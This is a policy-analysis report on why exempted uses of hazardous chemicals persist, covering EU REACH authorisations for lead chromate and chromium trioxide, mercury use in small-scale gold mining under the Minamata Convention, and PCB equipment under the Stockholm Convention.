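A company that wants to keep using a substance listed under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, has to prove its case to the authorities, whereas a state that registers for an exemption under the Stockholm Convention does not. REACH therefore helps test the persistence claim, because a company that must prove that no substitute exists should find it hard to keep its exemption once there is one.

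### From identification to review

The process starts when the EU identifies a "substance of very high concern", for instance because it causes cancer. In December 2025 a committee of member states agreed to identify n-hexane, a solvent, because of its effects on the nervous system, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*. The chemicals agency, ECHA, puts these substances on a Candidate List and recommends some of them for Annex XIV, the authorisation list. The number added to Annex XIV depends partly on how many applications the agency can handle.

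An entry in Annex XIV sets a sunset date, after which nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation. It also sets a latest application date, at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by then may continue selling or using the substance past the sunset date until the European Commission decides.

Two expert committees at ECHA assess each application, one for risk and one for social and economic effects. They have ten months to draft their opinions, and outsiders can send them information about alternatives. The applicant then has up to a month to comment, and ECHA has 15 days to send the final opinions to the Commission, according to ClientEarth, an environmental law group. The Commission has three months to draft a decision, and member states vote on it. On this timetable, a company that applied 18 months before the sunset date would see a draft decision after about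 14 and a half months, so it would rarely need the right to continue using the substance past that date while awaiting a decision.

The Commission sets the length of each authorisation's review period case by case. A holder that wants to continue must submit a review report before the period ends.

### What an applicant has to show

Article 60 of REACH allows approval only if the risk is adequately controlled, or if the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The two main court cases on the burden of proof both concern the second ground.

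The applicant must submit a safety report and an analysis of alternatives. The analysis must cover the risks of each alternative, whether switching is technically and economically feasible, and any relevant research the applicant is doing. If the analysis identifies a suitable alternative, the applicant must add a substitution plan with a timetable.

An alternative can work for most companies but not for the applicant. According to a note published by ECHA, assessors did not consider whether alternatives were available in general until a 2019 court judgment required it. ClientEarth (2019) interprets the same judgment to mean that a substitution plan can't rely only on the applicant's view of what is feasible.

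The socio-economic committee weighed the benefits of chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, by estimating what job losses alone would cost society if the use stopped. It found that these benefits clearly exceeded the monetary value of the worst-case health damage. Such a comparison will usually favour an industry with many workers, which leaves the test of alternatives as the main obstacle to approval.

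### A record of few refusals

The Commission had received almost 200 applications for authorisation by February 2021 and rejected only a few, according to *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021), an article published by a campaign group. As of 2017, no opinion from ECHA's committees had disagreed with an applicant's conclusion that the Commission should grant the authorisation, and ECHA's management board thought this left the process open to criticism.

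A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the test is easy, because companies with a good substitute may not apply and those with a weak case may withdraw before a decision. The European Commission's list *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), updated in March, covers every application that has reached a final committee opinion. It includes refusals and withdrawals, some of them for lead chromate and chromium trioxide, according to the regulatory news service CDX. Many of the authorisations have expired.

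The European Commission was still approving applications in early 2026. On 4 February it granted one application only in part (European Commission, 2026). On 20 February it authorised a Portuguese company to use chromium trioxide on plastic car parts (European Commission, 2026).

Companies that switched to alternatives without applying don't appear in these files, but companies can also have other reasons for not applying. For instance, nobody applied to keep using the UV-328 that was later found in aircraft, perhaps because manufacturers had added it outside the EU, where they needed no authorisation.

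A lapsed authorisation is just as hard to interpret, because it does not necessarily mean that companies have replaced the substance. One authorisation covered the use of chromium trioxide on tin-plated steel until September 2024, and its holders never asked to extend it. Companies that had relied on it had obtained their own authorisations for the same use, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025).

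Decisions have also taken much longer than the law provides for. The supplier of two lead chromate pigments waited almost 34 months, and the main applicants for chromium trioxide waited about five years. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission systematically missed its deadline and called this maladministration.

### Lead chromate in road paint

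Lead chromate pigments give paint a bright, durable yellow or red. They can also cause cancer and harm reproduction, so the EU added two of them to Annex XIV in 2012. The supplier DCC Maastricht applied in November 2013 to sell them for six uses, including paint for steel bridges and yellow road markings.

Two member states and Norway told the Commission that nobody on their territory used these pigments for road markings. One of the two member states had banned them for that purpose 20 years earlier. The Commission still proposed to authorise all six uses, and 23 member states voted in favour, three voted against and two abstained. The September 2016 decision allowed DCC Maastricht to sell up to 3,000 tonnes of the pigments a year.

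The authorisation applied only where no alternative could perform well enough. The Commission also required paint makers and other users to send ECHA detailed proof by June 2017 that they needed the pigments. Sweden, which had voted against the decision, sued. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019, and the Commission appealed.

The Commission accepted that the applicant had to prove the absence of alternatives, but argued that the General Court had demanded impossible certainty, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment. The European Court of Justice rejected this reading in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The Commission may authorise a use if only negligible uncertainties remain after it has examined enough reliable information in detail. It must refuse if the applicant has not proved its case.

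By this standard, the Commission granted the authorisation too early. The law requires it to settle the question of alternatives before giving permission, but it asked users to prove their need afterwards. The court also held that allowing the pigments only where nothing else will do was not a real limit, because this condition repeats the legal test and leaves users to apply it.

The Commission had admitted that alternatives were on the market but argued that none was suitable, because it had chosen to accept no loss of performance. The court said that such a threshold would be unlawful because it would tend to prevent substitution, one of the law's main purposes. This may be the most important part of the judgment, because a new product rarely matches an established one in every respect, so under the Commission's threshold almost any listed substance could have stayed in use.

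The road markings are good evidence for the persistence claim, because at least one country had managed without the pigments for two decades and the EU still authorised their use elsewhere. The evidence from the other uses is less clear, because a pigment on a steel bridge or a petrochemical pipe may have to withstand harsher conditions.

The review period seems to have ended two uses of the pigments that the original assessment did not stop. The authorisation for road markings and for professional painting of metal was due to end in May 2019, and DCC Maastricht did not ask to renew it for either use. The company may have found that its customers no longer needed the pigments, or doubted that it could prove they did.

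### One application for more than 1,500 plating sites

A manufacturer or importer can apply on behalf of all its customers. This saves hundreds of small firms from each preparing an application, but the applicant then has to describe conditions in factories it doesn't run.

In 2015 a group of companies including the German chemical manufacturer Lanxess applied for six broad uses of chromium trioxide. They estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU might use it for functional chrome plating, which makes metal parts harder and more resistant to wear. Their figures for workers' exposure at these sites came from 23 companies in seven countries, less than 2% of the total. For surface treatment in aerospace and other industries, they estimated 889 sites and had measurements from 11 companies.

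ECHA's risk committee called this a major weakness, because plating sites differ in ventilation, automation and the size of the parts they treat. It would not endorse the applicants' calculated exposure level as safe. The socio-economic committee concluded that there were generally no suitable alternatives, but the uses were so broad that it couldn't rule out that companies could already switch for some products.

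The European Parliament objected to the draft authorisation in March 2019. The Commission removed plating with a decorative character from the draft and authorised the other five uses in December 2020. Parliament then sued over most of the remaining authorisation. The Court of Justice ruled for Parliament in April 2023, and the judgment is published in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023).

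The court applied the test from the Swedish case to the evidence on risk as well as on alternatives. The Commission had described the uncertainty about workers' exposure as significant, so it could hardly claim that it was negligible. ECHA replied that its socio-economic committee had allowed for this by assuming the worst case. That is sensible if the data show how bad the worst case could be, but measurements from 23 companies may have missed the most dangerous of 1,590 sites.

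The Commission also argued that nobody could expect measurements from every site. The court agreed but said the data still had to be representative. If covering more sites justified weaker evidence, the broadest applications would have to meet the lowest standard of proof.

The Commission had tried to deal with the uncertainty over alternatives by authorising chromium trioxide only where a product needed one of the substance's "key functionalities", such as hardness or corrosion resistance. The court found that this did not solve the problem, because a part may need to be hard even though another coating could make it hard enough. The Commission had not specified how hard a part had to be, so users could choose a standard that only chromium trioxide could meet.

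The Commission warned that a stricter approach could require thousands or even millions of separate assessments, which would exceed ECHA's capacity and slow the listing of other dangerous substances. Companies might then replace the few regulated chemicals with others that are less regulated and less well understood. These practical objections are serious, but the court did not accept them as reasons to authorise a use without the required proof.

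The Commission has since settled on a compromise under which applicants may group similar products instead of assessing each one, but must justify the performance that each group needs. A company that says its customers would reject a substitute must show that it tried to persuade them. The Commission found that 12 pending applications fell short, mostly because the applicants had not justified the performance they claimed to need. It asked them for more information instead of refusing the applications. It also chose not to reopen similar authorisations that nobody had challenged in time, so existing users face the stricter standard only when they apply for renewal.

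### Use while an application is pending

Parliament won its case, but the companies covered by the authorisation did not have to stop using chromium trioxide. The original application had arrived on time, so it legally counted as still pending once the court annulled the authorisation.

| From | Legal position of chromium trioxide | Could the companies covered use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2017 | Sunset date, with the application pending | Yes, without authorisation conditions |
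| 18 December 2020 | Authorised by the Commission | Yes, with conditions |
| 20 April 2023 | Annulled in part, but the court kept the decision in effect for a year | Yes, with conditions |
| 20 April 2024 | Application pending again for the annulled uses | Yes, without the annulled conditions |

By May 2025, more than seven and a half years after the sunset date, the Commission still had not made a new decision. The authorisation's conditions had applied for less than half of that time. General workplace exposure limits continued to apply, and some companies may have followed the old conditions voluntarily, as the holder of another annulled authorisation partly did.

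The same problem had arisen with the lead chromate pigments. The General Court thought that annulling the authorisation would take them off the market. The Court of Justice pointed out that annulment would instead allow DCC Maastricht to go back to selling them as a pending applicant, without the annual limits or the 2019 end date for two of the uses. The court therefore kept the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision.

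A company that applies before the latest application date may continue its use until the authorities decide. This right has a fair purpose, since a company shouldn't have to close because officials are slow. But it weakens the burden of proof, because an applicant with a poor case benefits from every delay, including delays caused by its own incomplete evidence.

In the chromium case, this has also made a refusal harder. Two groups that include most of the companies covered had asked to renew the authorisation, but the annulment made their requests void. The Commission now treats these requests as new applications, which were filed too late to give the companies any right to continue. Most of the companies therefore depend on the 2015 application that the court found inadequate. If the Commission refused it, they would have to stop until they got their own authorisations, so the Commission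 has a strong reason to decide the newer applications first.

The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission apply the burden of proof as the law sets it out, which means refusing applicants who have not proved their case. This would shorten some delays, but the Commission would have to accept that some factories might close.

### From authorisation to restriction

The 2023 judgment left hundreds of companies unsure whether they could rely on their supplier's application. Many filed their own, and the consultancy Sagentia attributed much of the surge in applications to the judgment. Chromium came to dominate the committees' work. CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026) reports that they agreed 11 draft opinions on applications in March 2026, all of them about chromium.

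In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead, which is a general rule that applies to every company, so nobody has to apply for permission. ECHA linked the request to the growing number of applications. Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances* (2025) also cites the volume of applications and the resulting delays as background.

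The first plan covered chromium trioxide and related acids. ECHA then found that companies might switch to other compounds of hexavalent chromium, the toxic form of the metal, if the restriction left those under authorisation. The proposal now covers 13 compounds. It sets limit values for different categories of use and gives companies 18 months to improve their safety measures, according to ChemLinked.

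A plating firm seeking authorisation must prove that it has no suitable alternative, whereas under the proposed limits it would have to prove that its exposure and emissions are low enough. That is much easier to check, and workers in the worst plants could benefit sooner than they would from years of individual applications. But a firm that meets the limits would have less reason to look for a substitute, so the use could continue long after one exists.

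The restriction was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. ECHA's socio-economic committee had agreed a draft opinion, and a public consultation on it ran until 17 August, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). The Commission and the member states make the final decision. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers REACH and Chromium VI substances* (2023) estimated that they would adopt the restriction in 2027.

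In a 2026 decision, the Commission extended many existing chromium authorisations to 1 July 2030, according to CDX. If the restriction is adopted in 2027 with an 18-month transition, it will apply before these authorisations expire, so their holders may never have to prove their need again to renew them.

A wider reform of REACH might have dealt with the delays. It was meant to improve and simplify both authorisation and restriction, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose the revision, saying companies needed legal certainty. Chemical industry groups supported the decision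 and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. The Commission can still make smaller changes with the approval of member states' committees, but the right to continue while an application is pending is part of the regulation itself.

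## Field measurement: mercury in small-scale gold mining

Exemption registers rarely show what happened to a use in practice. Researchers know more about small-scale gold mining, the largest use of mercury, because they have estimated its emissions and measured mercury in air, wildlife and people. The Minamata Convention allows this use without an expiry date, so it is a permitted purpose. Its estimated emissions have risen by about half since 2010, but the estimates are rough, and miners also use mercury in countries that forbid it.

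### What the treaty requires

Down To Earth describes how miners usually mix mercury with gold ore and then burn it to extract the gold. The mercury binds to specks of gold to form a soft alloy called amalgam. Heating the amalgam releases the mercury as vapour, which miners and their neighbours breathe. Mercury that reaches rivers builds up in fish.

Article 7 of the *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (UNEP, 2013) requires governments to take steps to reduce mercury use in small-scale gold mining and, "where feasible", eliminate it. The treaty sets no target or deadline. Each government decides whether such mining on its territory is "more than insignificant". If it is, the government must notify the secretariat, submit a national action plan (normally within three years), and review its progress every three years after that.

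Annex C requires each plan to include a baseline estimate of mercury use, a national reduction target and action to eliminate four practices:

- adding mercury to all of the ore instead of concentrating the gold first
- burning amalgam in the open
- burning amalgam in residential areas
- using cyanide on material that contains added mercury, without removing the mercury first

A miner who concentrates the ore and heats the amalgam in a closed device that recaptures the vapour could avoid all four and still use mercury.

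The trade rules keep some mercury available to miners. A party may export mercury for any use the treaty allows, including small-scale gold mining, if the importing country consents in writing. But the treaty restricts where the mercury can come from.

| Source of mercury | May a party supply it for gold mining? |
|---|---|
| New mercury mines | No, because parties may not open them |
| Mercury mines that were operating when the country joined | No, and they must close within 15 years |
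| Excess mercury from closed chlor-alkali plants | No, it must go to disposal |
| Other sources, such as recycled mercury | Yes |

These rules appear to have a gap, because a country outside the treaty has to certify that its mercury doesn't come from a new mine or a closed chlor-alkali plant, but doesn't have to rule out old mines. Paperwork is also incomplete. According to IPEN's *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury Sixth Conference* (2025), 16 parties reported, without explaining why, that they had neither obtained consent for all their exports nor relied on a general consent. Some of them may have exported no mercury.

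### Whether a ban would have kept mining countries out

Negotiators had largely settled the rules on small-scale gold mining before their last session. *ASGM and Mercury Trade*, a November 2012 briefing by the Zero Mercury Working Group (a coalition of environmental and health groups), reported that only the rules on trading mercury for this use were still open. At the final session in January 2013, the EU proposed a deadline for closing mercury mines, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By then governments were arguing about mercury supply rather than whether to allow its use in gold mining, so the late negotiations provide little evidence of how mining countries would have responded to a ban.

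Governments had practical reasons to resist a ban. About 20 million people in more than 80 countries work in small-scale gold mining and produce a fifth of the world's gold, according to Global Issues' *UN environment agency tackles mercury-tarnished gold mining industry* (2023). UNEP notes that most of them live in rural areas with few other ways to earn a living. Many also work without licences, which makes them hard to inspect. Researchers quoted in Mongabay's *International mercury regulations fail to protect the environment, public health* (2023) say many miners have only learned to use mercury and wrongly believe that cleaner methods recover less gold.

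These reasons could have led a government to reject a ban and stay out of the treaty, or to join and fail to enforce the ban.

Most countries that acknowledge significant mining of this kind have joined the treaty. By May 2025, 51 parties, about a third of the membership, had notified the secretariat of such mining, according to the Minamata Convention's *Matters for consideration by the Conference of the Parties* (2025). Only four countries outside the treaty had given notice. This fits the claim that permitting the use widened membership, but funding is a competing explanation. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund, had paid for 50 countries to develop their plans, and countries that had signed but not ratified also had to give notice to get this money.

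The Philippines banned mercury in small-scale mining in 2012, a year before governments adopted the treaty. If the treaty had banned this use instead of permitting it, the country wouldn't have had to change its law, although the treaty ban might have drawn more attention to poor enforcement.

### Rising emissions and uncertain estimates

The most recent global figures come from drafts prepared for the treaty's first effectiveness evaluation by scientists the parties nominated. According to the Minamata Convention's *Executive summary of the OESG Scientific Report* (2026), human activity released about 1,860 tonnes of mercury into the air in 2022, and gold mining accounted for half, or roughly 930 tonnes.

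| Source of emissions | Main treaty rule | Change, 2010–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale gold mining | Reduce, and eliminate where feasible | +49% |
| Chlor-alkali production | Stop using mercury by 2025, unless exempt | −49% |
| Coal burning | Control emissions | −21% |
| Metal production | Control emissions | +18% |
| Cement production | Control emissions | +26% |

Chlor-alkali emissions had already fallen by about 90% between 1970 and 2010, before the treaty took effect in August 2017, so the deadline may not explain the difference between chlor-alkali production and gold mining. Inspectors can also watch a small number of large factories much more easily than millions of miners. Emissions linked to mercury in products appear to have increased moderately even though many of those products have phase-out dates, so a deadline doesn't guarantee a quick fall.

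Mercury emissions from small-scale gold mining grew fastest in Africa. The Minamata Convention's *Draft OESG Scientific Report* (April 2026) puts African emissions at 233 tonnes in 2010 and 429 in 2020. In Latin America they rose from 208 tonnes to 297 over the same period. Rising gold prices probably explain part of the increase. In the foreword to the convention's *Progress Report 2024* (2025), its executive secretary, Monika Stankiewicz, mentioned rising gold prices and rising mining emissions together.

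These figures are calculated rather than measured, and come mainly from EDGAR, an EU database that estimates emissions from statistics on economic activity and assumptions about how much each activity emits. The Minamata Convention's scientists warn that there is little information on what countries have recently done to cut emissions from gold mining. If miners have started to capture the mercury vapour, the estimates may not account for it. The scientists also believe that emissions from mining are underreported, which would make the true total higher.

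Older estimates used other methods, so comparing them with the new ones can mislead. The UN's 2018 assessment estimated mercury emissions from gold mining at 838 tonnes, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). That was 38% of global emissions in 2015, the Zoï Environment Network (2024) reports. The increase from 38% to 50% is partly due to the figures coming from different sources.

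National estimates usually multiply the amount of gold that miners produce by the mercury they use per gram. If a country's miners produce 10 tonnes of gold a year, they need 15 tonnes of mercury at 1.5 grams per gram of gold and 50 tonnes at 5 grams. Governments choose this ratio in different ways, and some extrapolate from a small sample of mines. The estimates for Madagascar and Burundi rose more than tenfold after national surveys. Delve's *State of the Artisanal and Small-Scale Mining Sector 2020* (2020) attributes the increases partly to better information. A government that starts measuring properly can therefore appear to be failing to reduce mercury use.

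Total use is also hard to establish. IPEN cites an estimate of about 2,000 tonnes a year, which it considers too low, and reports that known use has stayed roughly the same for five years. Spread across 20 million miners, that is 100 grams each a year. Philippine mining operators told the environmental group BAN Toxics that they used 20 to 40 kilograms a month, according to the group's *Minamata Convention COP6 CSOs urge immediate action toward a just transition* (2025). Even the lower figure is 2,400 times the average per miner. These operators may employ many people, but the gap is also consistent with IPEN's suspicion that the global estimate is too low.

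In 2020 gold mining produced about 84% of Africa's mercury emissions and 80% of Latin America's. In the ten-state bargaining example, an exemption was better than a strict ban only if the chance that reluctant states would stay out exceeded the exempted share of their use. By that rule, permitting mercury in gold mining was worthwhile only if countries in these regions were, roughly, at least 80% likely to reject a ban. But the example assumes that members obey the treaty and that joining ends all their other emissions, which the Minamata Convention doesn't require. If a ban would have removed only a quarter of Africa's mining emissions, the threshold falls from 84% to about 57%. If it would have removed none, any risk of losing members favours the permission.

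### Mercury in air, wildlife and people

Direct measurements avoid some of these assumptions, but scientists have taken the fewest where mining is most common. Mercury levels fell at 49% of the 77 air-monitoring sites with at least five years of data, showed no trend at 49% and rose at 1%. Most of the sites are in the northern hemisphere, in regions that have cut industrial emissions, so these trends are weak evidence about gold mining.

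Newer samplers that need no pump cover more of the world. In West and Central Africa they recorded an average of 14.48 nanograms of mercury per cubic metre of air, about ten times the global average of 1.46. Levels at some sites in known mining areas sometimes exceeded health guidelines, according to the Minamata Convention's scientists. These samplers haven't operated long enough to reveal a trend. The scientists excluded eight sites with extreme readings from their regional comparisons, which is normal statistical practice but may have removed some of the worst mining areas.

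Evidence from wildlife has similar gaps. Only 31% of the samples researchers submitted came from the past decade, and most couldn't be used to reliably distinguish polluted places from unpolluted ones. The data on mercury releases to water from gold mining were too uncertain to include in the global estimates.

People can absorb mercury without going near a mine, mostly by eating contaminated fish. IPEN's *Minamata Convention COP-6* (2025) describes a study of women in Indigenous communities in Peru and Nicaragua, nearly all of whom had mercury levels several times the safe limits. This is good evidence of a serious hazard in these communities. It doesn't show whether exposure has changed since the treaty took effect, which would require earlier measurements from the same communities.

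The scientists also planned to estimate what emissions would be without the treaty, but the April 2026 draft still had a blank space for that estimate.

### Replacing mercury at the mine

Continued mercury use supports the persistence claim only if miners have a workable alternative, and at least some do. GEF IEO, the fund's evaluation office, found that completed projects had reduced mercury use in the areas where they operated. IPEN told the parties in 2023 that many countries have replaced mercury with cyanide and other chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). Cyanide is also poisonous, so miners need training and safe waste disposal before they switch.

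These projects are tiny compared with the problem. The main one, planetGOLD, now includes 27 countries and aims to cut mercury use by 512 tonnes. By June 2024 it had prevented 33.8 tonnes of mercury emissions and helped about 12,400 miners towards legal status, according to the Minamata Convention's secretariat. The emissions prevented equal less than 2% of one year's estimated mercury use, and the programme helped about one miner in 1,600.

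National plans have produced even less evidence of results. Of the 51 parties that reported significant mining, 35 had submitted a plan by mid-2025. Brazil and Bolivia, which gave notice in 2019, had not submitted theirs. When the secretariat first asked for progress reviews, four parties responded, but none sent a review. Two attached their original plans, one sent a study of the sector and one sent a legal report. In 2024 the GEF approved funding for countries to carry out the reviews, so the next round may be more useful.

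### National bans and smuggling

National bans on mercury in mining give some idea of what an international ban might do. More than a decade after the Philippine ban, miners there told BAN Toxics they usually bought mercury from hardware stores and gold-buying shops. The group also found sellers on Facebook Marketplace, Lazada and Shopee. BAN Toxics thought illegal trade was a more likely source than dental clinics, which an earlier national report had blamed for diverting their supplies.

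Colombia's ban took effect in 2018, but IPEN lists the country, alongside Peru and Bolivia, as a destination for large quantities of mercury that organised criminals help to smuggle out of Mexico. Bolivia has allowed miners to use mercury, so permission evidently doesn't prevent illegal trade either. Smuggled mercury may be cheaper or easier to get, and miners without a licence may prefer a seller who doesn't check for one.

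Illegal mercury trade is a common problem. Of the 51 parties that commented on difficulties with the treaty for 2021 and 2022, 14 reported trade problems that might be linked to small-scale mining. Some of the supply comes from illegal mercury mines. According to IPEN (2025), such mines operate on a large scale in Mexico and Indonesia, and their output doesn't appear in global trade data.

This evidence weakens the claim that miners still use mercury mainly because the treaty permits it. Bans may still have some effect, because use in the Philippines and Colombia might have been higher without them. A fair test would measure mercury use per gram of gold before and after a ban, and compare the change with that in similar countries that regulate mercury use instead, but the national baselines are too inconsistent for this comparison.

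### The 2025 decision and the 2032 proposal

When the parties met in November 2025, Brazil proposed stronger measures to trace gold and support families who depend on mining. Delegates also argued over whether to widen the decision from small-scale mining to any gold mining that uses mercury, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Supporters wanted to cover larger illegal operations, while others objected that this went beyond Article 7. The treaty defines small-scale mining as the work of individuals or small enterprises with limited investment and production, so a large illegal mine may not fit that definition.

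In the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/8* (2025), the parties compromised by referring to gold mining "including artisanal and small-scale gold mining" in the preamble. They called for overdue plans and progress reviews and encouraged governments to make gold buyers more responsible for where their gold comes from, but did not set an end date.

IPEN wants two amendments, one to end the legal mercury trade and another to ban mercury in small-scale gold mining from 2032. According to IPEN, Marcos Orellana, the UN Special Rapporteur on toxics and human rights, supports both and also wants mercury mines closed by 2027. The campaigners hope a government will propose the amendments for the next conference, in June 2027, where the parties will also consider the effectiveness evaluation. The Zero Mercury Working Group's *Comments on the draft scientific report of the Open-ended Scientific Group*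 (2026) asked the evaluators to address Article 7 as an "apparently ineffective provision".

IPEN argues that the current permission to use mercury in small-scale gold mining encourages governments to tolerate its use and implies that gold mining can't work without it. It also expects a trade ban to make mercury much more expensive, pushing miners towards other methods. Under a ban, customs officers could seize almost any shipment without investigating its purpose. The United States and the EU already prohibit mercury exports.

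The enforcement argument is stronger than the one about price. Suppose a gram of gold sells for $100 and a miner uses two grams of mercury, at 20 cents a gram, to extract it. If the price of mercury rose tenfold, the miner would pay only $3.60 more. High prices would also reward smugglers and illegal mines. Miners might respond more to evidence that another method recovers as much gold, and to the equipment and training to use it. IPEN's *Global Mercury Trade* acknowledges that a phase-out would need a major effort by donors to supply both.

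Critics of a ban usually argue that it would drive mercury use underground. Miners who fear arrest may avoid health workers and trainers, and may burn amalgam in hidden places without equipment to capture the vapour. According to planetGOLD, Stankiewicz has argued for formalisation, which means bringing miners into the legal economy, and for keeping the process simple. The risk of driving use underground is a serious objection to punishing individual miners, but a weaker one to an end date announced years in advance. Much of the trade is already underground. The Philippines has taken part in planetGOLD despite its ban, so a government can prohibit mercury and still work with the people who use it.

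An end date would also threaten membership less now than it might have in 2013. An amendment to the treaty's text binds only the parties that ratify it, so a mining country could reject the 2032 date and remain a member under the existing rules. The risk is that the countries with the most mining would reject it. A trade ban could still affect them, because countries that ratified it would stop exporting mercury to them, but it would not affect mercury from illegal mines within their own borders.

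## Inventories of equipment and stockpiles: how exempted uses become hard to end

The owner of an electrical transformer can use a banned oil for decades without buying more, whereas small-scale gold miners have to keep buying mercury. Equipment like transformers can keep a use going after its exemption ends, or give governments a reason to extend the exemption. The result is lock-in, where ending the use costs more than it did when the parties granted the exemption.

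Exempted uses can be hard to end for at least four reasons. Equipment that needs the chemical may outlast the exemption. Stockpiles may keep the chemical available after production stops. Past investment that a firm can't recover lowers its cost of continuing the use. The owners of these assets may also organise to get the exemption renewed. Each cause needs its own remedy. Closing factories, for instance, doesn't remove existing stockpiles. Those will eventually run out, but an organised industry can keep asking for more time.

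### Why a plant that is already paid for keeps running

Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build, lasts 20 years and makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year, with running costs of $1,000 a tonne. For investors to get a 10% return, the plant has to earn about $1,175 a tonne on top of its running costs. They will build it only if they expect a price of at least $2,175 a tonne.

Closing the plant would not recover the $100 million spent to build it, so the owner does better to keep it open at any price above $1,000. If a substitute then goes on sale at $1,500, nobody would build another plant, but until the existing plant wears out, it can undercut the substitute. The same would be true of a data centre whose owner has already bought its AI chips.

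An expiry date can keep an exempted use from becoming hard to end if investors believe the date before they build. To recover their money in five years instead of 20, they would need a price of about $3,638 a tonne, so few would go ahead. An investor who expects an extension and builds anyway can later earn up to $5 million a year by selling just below the substitute's price, and so has a good reason to lobby for the extension.

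Users don't always agree about renewal, though. When South Korea asked for more time to use its PFOA firefighting foam, the United Firefighters Union of Australia objected, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The foam's owners have to pay for any replacement, while firefighters have to work with the old foam.

### PCBs in electrical equipment

The largest case of lock-in under the Stockholm Convention involves polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). Manufacturers used them in transformers and capacitors to reduce the risk of explosions, and also in paints and building sealants. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) puts total production at about 1.3 million tonnes between 1930 and 1993. Western countries began to restrict PCBs in the 1970s, some 30 years before the convention took effect.

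The Stockholm Convention bans the production and new uses of PCBs but exempts articles already in use. Harte (2025) explains in *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention* that parties must make "determined efforts" to remove PCB equipment from use by 2025 and to manage the waste safely by 2028. Under this wording, a government could miss both dates without clearly breaking the treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that both goals seemed out of reach in April 2025, with only 30% of countries on track.

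Nobody has a global count yet of what remained when the 2025 date passed. Governments had until 31 August 2026 to send in national reports, and the parties will review progress in 2027, according to Harte's *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention* (2025). The latest official totals, in the Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination*, are for 2020.

| Quantity | Tonnes |
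|---|---|
| PCBs ever produced | 1,046,000–1,512,000 |
| PCB waste disposed of by 2020 | 581,240 |
| PCBs in national inventories in 2020 | 639,057 |

The last two figures add up to about 1.22 million tonnes, which is within the range for production. But the production figure counts only the pure chemical, while the waste figures include diluted oil and contaminated equipment, so the match doesn't show that governments have found nearly all the PCBs. Melymuk and colleagues estimate that dilution and poor management turned the original 1.3 million tonnes into 17 million tonnes of contaminated material, of which more than 10 million remain.

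The inventories are also incomplete. Of the 174 parties that had submitted reports, 72 had only partial or preliminary inventories. Many of these cover only transformers, or only public electricity companies, so they may miss half of all PCB uses. Where officials have looked, they have often found equipment still running. In Myanmar, 110 of the 119 transformers above the convention's contamination threshold were in active use, according to *Assessment of Perceptions and Cancer Risks of Workers*.

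Between 2000 and 2016, countries eliminated about 200,000 tonnes of PCB material a year. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* cites an estimate that 14 million tonnes were left to manage, which would take 70 years at that rate. It puts the cost at $14–70 billion. A presentation published by UNITAR, the UN's training institute, gives a figure of $3.47 billion. At $5,000 a tonne, the average cost of past internationally funded projects, that would pay for about 694,000 tonnes. This is close to the amount in national inventories, so the lower estimate may leave out most unrecorded material.

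Either way, the available money is small. In December 2024 the Global Environment Facility (GEF) approved a programme with $43.8 million in grants and $163 million from partners, according to the BRS Secretariat (2024), which serves the Stockholm Convention. The total is about 6% of even the lower estimate. According to the GEF, the programme tries to get more from this money by showing electricity companies the benefits of newer, more efficient equipment. This is a sensible approach to equipment that companies have already paid for, because an old transformer may waste enough electricity to justify replacing it.

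Disposal costs give owners another reason to keep old equipment. Disposing of a 782-kilogram transformer, the median in the US register, would cost about $3,900 at the same average rate. Some owners avoid paying. In Malawi, people poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. In the Dominican Republic, transformer shop owners diluted the oil to escape the disposal rules and sold illegal foundries what they had removed. A deadline can therefore make pollution worse if owners have no affordable way to meet it.

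### Whether the PCB exemption caused the lock-in

Almost all the transformers covered by the PCB exemption were built before the convention existed, and the convention allows no new ones. Governments could not have switched them off at once without cutting off electricity. The exemption might still have prolonged their use, if owners would have replaced them sooner under a stricter rule.

Melymuk and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing places that had all stopped making or installing new PCB equipment by the mid-1980s but differed in how they treated old equipment.

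| Place | Rule for existing equipment | Pure PCBs at the start | Pure PCBs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Deadlines for ending use, under a 2008 law | 424 tonnes (2006) | 0.8 tonnes (2016) |
| Czechia | EU law required removal of the most contaminated equipment by 2010 | 460 tonnes (2005) | 2.8 tonnes (2016) |
| United States | No national deadline | 770 tonnes (2006) | 776 tonnes (2020) |

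Comparing Canada with the United States suggests that ending PCB production is not enough, and that a deadline for old equipment can work quickly when a government enforces it. Canada sent inspectors to 44 companies in 2015 and found 89% compliance. The United States, which is not a party to the convention, banned new PCB uses in 1979 but still had thousands of registered PCB transformers four decades later.

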